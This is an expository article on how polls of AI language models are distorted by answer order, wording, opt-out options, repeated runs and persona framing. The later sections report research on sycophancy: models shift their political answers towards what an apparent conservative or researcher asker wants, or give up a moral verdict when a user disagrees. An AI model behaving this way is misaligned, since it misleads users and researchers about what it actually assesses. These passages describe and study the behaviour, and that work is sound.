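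The question's wording had a large effect on the answers. In the neutral version, GPT-4o picked the answer named first for 63% of the English texts. When Braun turned that answer into a yes/no question, the model said "yes" for only 37%. Part of the drop may be an order effect, since the neutral version always named that answer first.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used opposite statements on a larger scale, giving 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". People who agree more with one kind agree less with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits). Models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with their opposites (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues attribute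 81–90% of the differences between models to this tendency to agree with both, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people.

Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so no single correction would work for all of them. The ten proprietary models were generally less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person. These results come from a personality test and may not carry over to questions about public policy. Still, a pollster who asks only "Is society prepared?" can't tell whether a "No" reflects a judgement about society or a tendency to answer "No".

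Changing a prompt's wording but not its meaning can also change the answer. When Röttger and colleagues varied the introductory phrase, for example by asking for the model's "thoughts" instead of its "view", GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), Schwager, Hau and colleagues had 13 small open-weight models fill in personality questionnaires while playing five different people. In most models, rewording the task instruction or changing the option symbols, say from 1–5 to A–E, changed the answers more than paraphrasing the statement did. For many statements, such superficial changes explained more of the variation than which person the model was playing. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and none could reason before answering, so the result may not apply to today's commercial chatbots.

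### When "cannot say" is an option

*Mind the Gap* let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. It added "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias, which rarely moved the models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

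Both findings can be true, because an opt-out can attract many votes without changing the ratio between the other answers. For example, a forced poll might give 80 "No" and 20 "Yes", while the same poll with a "cannot say" option might give 40 "No", 10 "Yes" and 50 "cannot say". "No" still beats "Yes" by four to one, but it no longer has a majority.

Models offered an opt-out sometimes take it even when they could have answered correctly. *MuSeToM* (2026) asked four models whether an event in a story had changed a character's belief. Adding an option for insufficient information reduced false reports of a change in the hardest stories from 41.7% to 35.0%. But it also reduced correct reports, in stories where the belief had changed, from 76.7% to 59.2%.

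Even the position of the opt-out can affect whether a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the "unknown" option in a test of social bias. The model abstained in 92.6% of cases when "unknown" came first and in about 95% when it came later. The overall rate hardly changed, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items.

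### For and against forcing a choice

The best argument for forcing a choice is that models are otherwise very good at avoiding one. A developer could train a model to answer "it depends" to every controversial question, and a poll that allowed this answer would not show which way the model leans. That lean may still matter when the model drafts a policy memo or picks which risks to mention. Forcing a choice also puts all models on the same scale, so nobody has to decide, as Bhargava did, whether "Yes, in some ways" is a yes.

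*Mind the Gap* partly supports this. When models could be neutral both about abstract values and in concrete dilemmas, they made so few clear choices that the value rankings from the two settings were barely correlated, or even negatively correlated. The rankings matched best when models could be neutral about the abstract values but had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, this raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A poll might therefore allow "cannot say" for "Is society prepared?" but force a choice between two ways of spending a city's emergency budget.

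Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice doesn't justify conclusions about its values. There is also some evidence that forced answers don't predict what models do in ordinary use. Einwiller and colleagues compared 14 models' questionnaire scores with how often the models endorsed authoritarian views in realistic writing tasks. The correlation was 0.01 for forced answers and 0.65 for written-out answers. Both figures are very uncertain because the study covered so few models, and the range for forced answers extends from −0.47 to 0.61.

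Forcing a choice is reasonable when someone wants to compare models, or to find out which way a model leans when it can't avoid the question. But the results are poor evidence of what a chatbot would tell its users, who mostly don't ask for a single-letter answer.

### Correcting for order and wording

Suppose that a pollster asks a model the running question many times, half the time with "No" in first place and half the time with "No" in second place. Researchers call this counterbalancing. The model answers "No" in 90% of the runs when "No" comes first and in 50% when it comes second. If c is the rate without an order effect and d is the effect of position, then

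c + d = 90%
c − d = 50%

so c = 70% and d = 20 percentage points. The average is 70%, and position moves it by 20 points either way. A columnist who used only the original order would report an undecided model, and one who used only the swapped order would report a nearly certain one.

The 70% figure depends on assuming that position adds and subtracts the same number of points. If position instead multiplies the odds by a constant, the corrected figure is 75%, because odds of 9:1 and 1:1 have a geometric mean of 3:1. This is one reason to publish the two original percentages along with the corrected one.

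Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that averaging results from both answer orders can hide a model's preference for a letter. A model that always answers "A" would choose "No" in 100% of the runs in one order and 0% in the other. Its average would be 50%, the same as a balanced model's. Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. On 11 of the 18, its most frequent letter was the same in both orders, which would happen by chance on about a third of the dilemmas for an indifferent model.

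Those results came from a subscription client that asked the model to answer with only a letter. When the researchers used the API directly, the share of such dilemmas fell from 61% to 39%, and to 22% with reasoning switched on. The apparent neutrality therefore came largely from how they had accessed the model.

Swapping the options does nothing about a habit of answering "No", so the pollster also needs a reverse-worded item, "Is society unprepared for advanced AI?" Invented results for both might look like this:

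| Question | "No" first | "No" second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is society prepared? | 90% "No" | 50% "No" | 70% "No" |
| Is society unprepared? | 70% "No" | 30% "No" | 50% "No" |

The model answered "No" 70% of the time to one question and 50% of the time to its opposite. A model without a lean towards either word would average 50% across the two. This one averages 60%, so it leans towards "No" by 10 points. To remove the lean, the pollster averages the answers that mean "unprepared", which are the 70% "No" to the original and the 50% "Yes" to the reversed question. The result is 60%. Meyer and colleagues use the same calculation for rating scales. If F is the average answer to the original statements, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

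bias = (F + R) / 2 − m
content = m + (F − R) / 2

The correction works only if the two questions are true opposites. A model that answered "No" to both might be treating society as partly prepared, which is a reasonable answer, but the formula would count it as bias. A third version of the question with the option "partly" would show whether this is happening.

### What a poll of models should report

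Published studies often omit details readers need to judge such effects. Of the 12 earlier studies of the Political Compass Test that Röttger and colleagues found, ten forced models to choose, and some of those did not publish the exact prompt. Eight did not report settings such as the temperature. Even *GYROval*, which reviews order effects at length, kept the options in a fixed order for its main test because of a pilot study that had no recorded sample size or effect sizes.

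A poll that wants readers to take its result seriously should report:

- the exact question, options and instructions, including any system prompt, and who wrote them
- the model version, the date, whether the pollster used an app or the API, and the settings for temperature and reasoning
- the number of runs, with separate results for each order of the options and for a reverse-worded item
- the results with and without "cannot say", with refusals and unusable replies in the total
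- how the pollster turned replies into options, with some full replies to check against
- whether the models saw one another's answers, and how they had voted before that

A short report on the invented model might read: "We asked the question 100 times in each order through the API, with reasoning off. The model said society was unprepared in 90% of runs when 'No' came first and 50% when it came second. When we reversed the question, it said society was unprepared in 50% of runs. When we added 'cannot say' as an option, it chose that in 65% of runs." Because the answer changed with the order, wording and options, it would be hard to present as what AI thinks.

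## Whether a model gives the same answer again

An answer to the running question can be stable in three ways:

- *Across runs:* the model gives the same answer when someone sends the identical prompt again in a new conversation.
- *Across wordings:* it gives the same answer to "Is society prepared for advanced AI?" and "Is society ready for advanced AI?", and to versions with the options reordered.
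- *Across tasks:* a model that answers "No" also treats society as unprepared when a user asks it to review a ministry's plans.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, almost any model will repeat its answer near temperature zero, but it may still change that answer when someone rewords the question. A view hardly counts as the model's if it disappears when the question changes slightly or when the model does practical work, so anyone who wants to report what a model "thinks" needs all three tests.

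### Repeated runs

Suppose that several models each answer a numerical question many times. The answers vary because the models differ from one another, and because each model varies from run to run. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from the differences between models. If B is the variance between models and W is the variance between runs of the same model, then

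r = B / (B + W)

A value of 1 means that every model repeats itself exactly. A value of 0 means that the models differ only by noise.

Averaging k runs of each model leaves B unchanged and divides W by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

B / (B + W/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it. In his study of 241 models, Kauk reports an intraclass correlation of 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five, which agrees with the formula:

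5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 2.70 / 3.16 = 0.85

Nearly half the variance in single answers was noise, and five runs removed most of it. Further runs help less. Ten would give a reliability of 0.92, and it would take 17 to reach 0.95.

The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the models differ, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose each model's answers vary by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation) from run to run. If the models' averages vary by 4 points, r is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80. If they vary by only 1 point, r is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, even though each model is as consistent as before. A low value can therefore mean that the models agree with one another. For a single model, the spread of its own answers is the more useful measure.

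For a yes/no item, a pollster can ask the model repeatedly and count the answers. If a model has a 70% chance of answering "No", the majority of five runs will be "No" about 84% of the time. With 100 runs, the share of "No" answers will usually fall within nine points of 70%.

More runs can't remove a bias that all the runs share. Suppose one wording makes a model 15 percentage points more likely to answer "No" than other reasonable wordings would. A thousand runs of that prompt will measure the inflated rate very precisely, but the small margin of error applies only to that prompt. The pollster can reduce this bias by averaging over several wordings.

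### Do the choices reveal stable preferences?

Researchers disagree about whether there is a stable preference behind such answers at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that there is, at least in large models. They took 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders and then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that

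P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are 1 apart and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Such scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The utilities of GPT-4o correlated strongly across seven languages, changes in phrasing and punctuation, and different option labels. They stayed similar even when the questions came after long passages of unrelated programming work.

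Newer models are just as orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models on four topics and used them to predict held-out choices. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic.

In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues describe such results as deeply ingrained biases, and add that the model's answers to direct questions may contradict them.

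In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied by having GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a rating scale. When the scale had four points and no midpoint, the model again favored some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth point, the model chose it in 100% of the comparisons. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* couldn't have revealed this because they all offered only two options.

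Supporters of forced choice can answer that "No preference" may be just what post-training taught the model to write. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, makes this argument, though it also calls for strict checks that the choices are stable. But *Mind the Gap* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which removing the two-option limit changed which values the models favored, from "protective" to "personal" ones. If that is typical, forced choices don't simply reveal a hidden leaning.

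Khan and colleagues have shown that GPT-4o does not state a national preference when it has an alternative. They haven't shown that the ten-to-one figure is wrong, because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. But the calculation itself gives a reason for doubt. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of saving N lives in country X as

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. When a model's choices depend less on the number of lives, a is smaller and the exchange rate is larger. With Δb = 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 if a is 1, but 10 to 1 if a is 0.2. An alarming exchange rate could therefore come from a slight preference for one country in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

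The scarcity of cycles is firmer evidence, but a model can avoid cycles without its choices reflecting what it values. A model that always chose the country that comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, but that wouldn't mean it valued Afghan lives most. The method can also hide instability. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that the method treats any inconsistency left over after the fit as random variation, although some of it could be a systematic effect of the context.

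The utilities would be more convincing if they also predicted what models do when they aren't choosing between two lettered options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting, or other outcome, with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. By contrast, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, even though the same utilities had predicted forced choices well.

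### Survey answers and job applications

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model's values resemble those of different countries depending on the question format.

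Comparing the effect of format on models with the differences between nations is a little unfair to the models, because people also react to the format of a survey. A better baseline would be the effect of the same format changes on human respondents.

In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters for jobs. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two versions that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six value dimensions, as did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues think these roles should not lead to different views of a letter's quality. That seems too strict. An employer and a coach may want different things from a letter, so some of the instability may have been sensible.

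All five models are now old, and Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in some narrower settings.

### Risk-taking in three tasks

Attitudes to risk may be one such setting. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a simulated drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each trial the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers graded the participant's decisions from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive).

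Two models can act differently because they rate the danger differently, or because they make different decisions at the same rating. To isolate the second cause, the researchers fitted a curve of each model's decisions against its own danger ratings. The area under the curve measures the model's boldness across all danger ratings.

Most models were consistent when they repeated identical trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5's danger ratings varied by only 0.2% of their average, but Qwen3-Max's varied by 20%. When a model's ratings were similar, it made its most common decision between 80% (Grok 4) and almost 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time.

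Consistency between tasks is harder to judge. The models' ranking from cautious to bold was the same in the medical and financial tasks, but its correlation with the drone ranking was 0.33, which is not statistically significant. Grok 4 was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, and without it all three rankings are identical. Sun and colleagues conclude that risk attitude is a stable property of most of the models.

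A random ranking would rarely match even after dropping the one model that doesn't fit. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, only 26, or about 4%, match a given order once the worst-fitting model is removed. The other five models therefore probably keep their ranks across these tasks. This is less useful to a hospital that has tested a model only on investments, because it can't tell whether its model is like those five or like Grok 4.

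Khan and colleagues also measured something different from Sun and colleagues, so the two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. If a new format made every model 20 points more likely to answer "No", the ranking of the models would stay the same while all their answers changed. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that the models mostly kept their order while their absolute thresholds varied between tasks. Stable ranks would help someone who wants to know which of six models is the most pessimistic about preparedness, but a journalist who wants to report a particular model's answer that society is unprepared needs the answer itself to be stable.

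### The same dilemma, told five times

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) tried to separate noise between runs from sensitivity to framing. Eight models gave 366,120 forced-choice responses at temperature zero, choosing between two values, two kinds of evidence or two sources. An item might set security against "universalism" (concern for all people and for nature) in a medical decision with a near deadline. The model wrote a concrete dilemma that fitted this description and then chose a side. Each description came in five variants, and the model wrote a new story for each.

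Lee's paired consistency score is the share of these groups of five in which the model made the same choice every time. For values, it ranged from 57.4% to 69.2%. When Lee resent some of the prompts unchanged three or four weeks later, the choices matched in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases. Lee concludes that most of the instability comes from framing.

Comparing the two ranges directly exaggerates the gap, because one measure requires five choices to match and the other only two. If every item is equally noisy, five identical prompts should all lead to the same choice about 80% of the time when two do so 91.7% of the time, and about 97% of the time when two do so 98.6% of the time. The observed scores for five choices are still clearly lower than this, so Lee's conclusion holds.

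Another of Lee's figures is uninformative, because any five choices between two options include at least three that agree. Lee reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every group, and takes this as confirmation that the models have "genuine, measurable preferences", but coin flips would also score 100%. All five flips would match in only about 6% of groups, so the paired consistency score is much better evidence that the choices aren't random.

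The score may also make the models look less consistent than they are. A model could reasonably put security first in a story about an outbreak on a ward and universalism first in one about who gets a scarce drug. Outsiders can't check how similar the five stories were, because the organisation Lee heads, which runs the benchmark, does not publish the scenario texts. Consistency was lowest for pairs such as security and universalism, which both ranked among the top three values of all eight models. This suggests that framing matters most when a model only slightly prefers one value to the other.

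### Consistent answers that are wrong

A model that passes every test of repetition can still be a poor measure of what the researcher wants to know. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, could check this because 100 Lithuanian employees had already filled in a 68-item questionnaire about work. They gave models each employee's profile, including age, education and job, and had them fill in the same questionnaire as that person would.

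Fourteen of the models were "decision models", which return a probability for each answer option and write no text. When the researchers sent 20 of the profiles again, between 89% and 100% of the answers matched the first ones after rounding, depending on the model.

The 47 text-writing models also scored high on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability that shows how closely answers to items on the same scale go together. Their median was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the real employees. The higher value was not an improvement, because the models' answers were too strongly correlated. The average correlation between items was 0.36 for the typical text-writing model and 0.22 for people.

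Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested whether the models' answers were related to one another in the same way as the human answers. In one test, they estimated how much attitudes to change affected work performance through engagement. On a scale where 1 means the same effect as in the human data, the median text-writing model scored 0.46. Two samples of 100 real people, compared with each other, scored only 0.56, so the median model's score is weaker evidence against the models than it looks.

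The models failed more clearly at predicting individuals' answers. As a baseline, the researchers ignored the profiles and used the frequencies of other employees' answers as the forecast for everyone. All 14 decision models did worse than this despite having each person's profile, with errors 6% to 55% larger than the baseline's. The task was hard, since even a statistical model fitted to real people's profiles and answers beat the baseline by only 1%.

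The researchers had 31 text-writing models each answer up to 20 times for each of about 30 people, and treated the repeated answers as a forecast. The errors were 41% to 104% larger than the baseline's, partly because the models repeated themselves too much. Their answers typically varied as much as an even choice among 1.4 options, while the real population's varied as much as an even choice among 3.9. A researcher who looked only at the repetitions would have mistaken this low variation for high reliability.

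The audit tested models as stand-ins for particular people, so its error rates don't apply to a model's own answer about preparedness. But anyone would have needed the employees' questionnaires to see that the models' consistent answers were poor predictions.

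## Whose view the answer expresses

A model that answers "No" to the running question every time, in any wording, may still not be expressing its own view. The view could belong to the people who wrote its training text, the raters who scored its replies, the company that set its rules, the character it plays or the person asking. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made this a research question in 2023 with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Leading models answered more like educated, liberal Americans than like the general public, according to the summary in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026).

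The resemblance could have several causes, and each needs a different test. Educated liberals may have written more of the training text, or raters may have preferred replies that sounded like them. The models may also have responded to signs that the person asking was from a university.

### A poll about slowing AI

Qualia Garden, a small independent project, asked 38 models whether they agreed with a statement about regulation that slows AI, and compared their answers with those of 839 people. Among the models, 55% chose "somewhat agree" and 3% (one model) chose "strongly agree", compared with 12% and 30% of the people. Overall, 58% of the models and 42% of the people agreed. A journalist could accurately report either that the models agreed more often or that the people were more likely to agree strongly.

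Training text that argues both sides, raters who like measured replies, or a company rule calling for balance could push a model towards "somewhat agree". To test for this, a pollster could give the same models a statement that nearly everyone accepts, such as that tobacco companies should not advertise to children. A model that only "somewhat agrees" with that too is avoiding the ends of the scale, so its answer about AI regulation is weak evidence of any view on AI.

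Some of Grok's answers cite the mission of its developer, xAI. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but the citation shows that xAI's description of itself reached the model, through training or a system prompt. One poll statement isn't enough to show whether that description also changed the answer. A researcher could test this by comparing Grok with other models on AI regulation and on subjects in which xAI has no stake, such as school meals. If Grok differs from the others only on AI, the company's influence is a good explanation.

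### The training text

The most direct way to see the influence of the training text is to question a model before and after post-training. A lean that exists before post-training probably comes from the text. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison with commercial models because companies seldom release the earlier version.

According to *Researchers*, a 2026 press release from the University of Copenhagen, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several leading models the statements from Danish candidate tests, which newspapers use to match voters with politicians. All the models came out at the centre or to the left of it. In a second experiment, the researchers created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and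 some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

A general left-wing bias doesn't explain this, because Liberal Alliance is a free-market party. The models' training data may have included more text about some parties than about others. Brandl points out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language and typically American sources, so nobody knows how much information they have about Danish politics. Counting how often each chatbot, given a candidate's answers, named that candidate's party would distinguish a lack of information about the parties from a bias toward some of them.

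### Raters and written rules

Companies also decide which replies to reward. OpenAI has asked people in several countries, about a third of them in the United States, to judge replies where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. It could then compare their judgements with its own principles. But OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies, so the participants influenced the rules only on questions the company had thought to ask. To measure the raters' influence on a model's answers, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model with different groups of raters.

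*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced a new version in February 2025, it said that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among its rules. Both are user-level rules, and the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) explains that users and developers can explicitly override such rules. It isn't obvious whether the instruction "answer with one letter only" counts as an override. The Spec changed again on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and what models can do, not political opinions.

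Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should by default "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should give balanced information on political questions, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build on Claude can turn off the default of balance, for instance for debate practice. The default against unsolicited opinions also doesn't cover a pollster's questions, because a pollster asks for an opinion.

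Under both sets of rules, a model should try to be accurate if it treats the preparedness question as factual, and present several sides if it treats the question as political. An answer of "it depends" may therefore reflect how the model classified the question rather than any assessment of hospitals or regulators.

The rules also contain the companies' own opinions about AI. Anthropic's constitution describes AI as possibly "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and says humanity is unlikely to manage the transition perfectly. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. A Claude model that calls society unprepared for advanced AI is therefore agreeing with a text that Anthropic trained it on. OpenAI's October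 2025 Spec describes AI in milder terms, comparing it with basic internet infrastructure.

These passages may have no effect on survey answers. An outsider could ask both companies' models how prepared society is for AI and for earthquakes. If Claude is more pessimistic about both, the passage on AI is unlikely to be the reason. If it is more pessimistic only about AI, Anthropic's influence becomes a more likely explanation, although other parts of the training could also be responsible. Only Anthropic could train a version without the passage and compare the two.

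### How the companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI tests ChatGPT for political bias. According to the press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the test looks for replies in which the model acts as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers a contested topic from one side. The report criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. The first criterion also rewards a model for not showing a political leaning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what its leaning is.

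In its post on political even-handedness, Anthropic says a model should not argue more persuasively for one side or refuse to engage with some arguments. To check for both faults, a tester can ask a model, in separate conversations, for an essay arguing that society is prepared for advanced AI and for one arguing that it isn't. If the second essay is longer and better argued, or the first has more disclaimers, the model leans towards "unprepared" even if it refuses to answer the question directly. This is a better test for a hidden lean than a forced choice, but it can't show whether the lean is a mistake, because the evidence may favour one side.

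Models don't fully follow their developers' rules, and OpenAI states in the Spec that its products do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against written rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. For these scores, the judge was a model from the same company, so it could share the faults it was meant to find. Both models are old, and Anthropic has since published a new constitution.

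### Chatbots that would not sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. A technology analyst asked ChatGPT and Gemini whether they would sign if they were academic researchers, and posted the answers on LinkedIn. IBTimes UK reported that both had declined.

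Both had declined, but only ChatGPT's reply gave an opinion on the statement. Its objections were that the statement targeted an undefined goal, that nobody could verify "scientific consensus" or "public buy-in", that no global body could enforce a ban, and that a ban might hold back safety research. Its alternative was regulation based on measurable risks. Gemini's reply was that an AI model cannot sign anything or take a personal stance, followed by arguments for and against.

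The analyst had assigned the model a persona, so the reply might be a prediction of what a typical academic would do rather than the model's own opinion. That prediction would be questionable, because the signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The analyst could have tested the persona's effect by having the model answer the same question as a worried parent and as an army general. The reply also suited OpenAI, which was trying to build very capable AI, but independent critics have raised the same objections. Someone could ask ChatGPT about a similarly worded ban on, say, cooling the climate by spraying particles into the air. If its answer included the same objections about vague conditions and missing enforcement, OpenAI's interests would be a less convincing explanation.

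An answer given without the persona would still express a character. OpenAI explains in the Spec that it has trained its models to play one participant in a conversation, the assistant. Anthropic observes that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes its general character. In Anthropic's example, a rule always to recommend professional help when a user brings up emotional topics might teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares most about protecting itself from blame. Similarly, a habit of declining to give political opinions could spread to partly factual questions, such as whether society is prepared.

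A trained refusal probably gives no information about the question asked. A reply gives information about something only if the reply would have been different had that thing been different. If training makes a model decline whatever it would otherwise have answered, the refusal reflects the developer's rule. Gemini would presumably have given the same refusal if asked to sign a petition to save a library, and America.gov's refusal to give a political judgement gives no information about the dangers of AI. A trained refusal can still be true, as Gemini's is, because it can't sign petitions.

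A middle position learned in training is harder to judge, because the evidence sometimes supports the middle. To test whether a model's answer depends on the facts, a researcher could describe two invented countries to it, one that had rehearsed its emergency plans and one that had none, and ask how prepared each was. A model that answers "somewhat prepared" about both has a habit of moderation. If its answers change with the facts, they depend at least partly on the descriptions, regardless of what made the model cautious.

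### The asker

Survey researchers have known for decades that people give different answers to different interviewers. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models for the same effect, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 items from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 items from Pew's surveys of Americans. With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three. The researchers then repeated the Political Compass Test, the quiz and the 500 survey items that most divide Democrats from Republicans, each time adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

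To score the survey items, they measured how far a model's answer was from the answers of each party's supporters. For a single reply and equally spaced options, their measure is

d = Σ_k p_k × |k − c| / (K − 1)

where K is the number of options, c is the option the model chose, and p_k is the share of the group that chose option k. Suppose a model picks "somewhat agree" on a four-point scale. If 40% of Democrats strongly agree, 40% somewhat agree and 20% somewhat disagree, its distance from them is 0.20. If the Republican shares are 10%, 20% and 40%, with the remaining 30% strongly disagreeing, the distance is 0.37, so the answer counts as closer to the Democrats'.

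The researchers also took the 30 most divisive items and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | "The asker wants the Democratic answer" (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One sentence about the asker moved every model from the Democratic to the Republican side on these items. Each model's share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell by between 28 and 62 percentage points. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed the midpoint, and GPT-4o moved towards it without crossing. Chance doesn't explain the shift, since repeated runs and a run at temperature zero gave nearly the same results.

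Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far towards the Republican asker as towards the Democratic one. This ratio is fragile because the shift towards the Democratic asker was very small, and in one of their robustness checks, with four runs per question, that shift averaged zero. The shift towards the Republican asker was only about three times as large when measured by the share of answers closer to the Democrats'. Some asymmetry is also expected, because a model that already gives Democratic answers to three quarters of the questions has little room to move further that way.

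They think part of the usual left lean is sycophancy. In their view, a model treats a bare multiple-choice question as coming from a researcher and gives the answer it predicts a researcher would like. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar person. But the imagined asker's average political position was almost exactly neutral, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A model might also name the Democratic answer as the expected one just because it treats that answer as correct.

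Another of their experiments suggests that most of the default lean doesn't depend on an imagined professor. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree. On the 30 most divisive items, these introductions changed the models' average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 when the asker was introduced as the conservative Republican. The lean therefore probably exists for most askers who don't reveal their politics, but it disappears for those who say they are conservative.

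The models may have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect. But they also found that the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign of adapting to an audience. This would be a weak argument even with more models, because if all of them ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest away would have moved furthest. Their better evidence is that a similar but weaker pattern appeared when the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because that introduction is hard to mistake for an instruction.

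A pollster could use the same design for preparedness, putting "I work on AI safety" before the running question in half of the runs and "I invest in AI companies" in the other half. This would also be a fair test of the complaint by Senator Sanders's critics that chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

### Where the yielding comes from

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to post-training, on the grounds that raters tend to reward agreement. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this by examining 741 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of 30 open models. Each test began with a short moral story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in half of the tests and "acceptable" in the other half. Then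 the user either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They defined capitulation as

P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

At one early stage of the model OLMo-3 7B, the verdict changed 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Without the second term, those changes would have counted as sycophancy.

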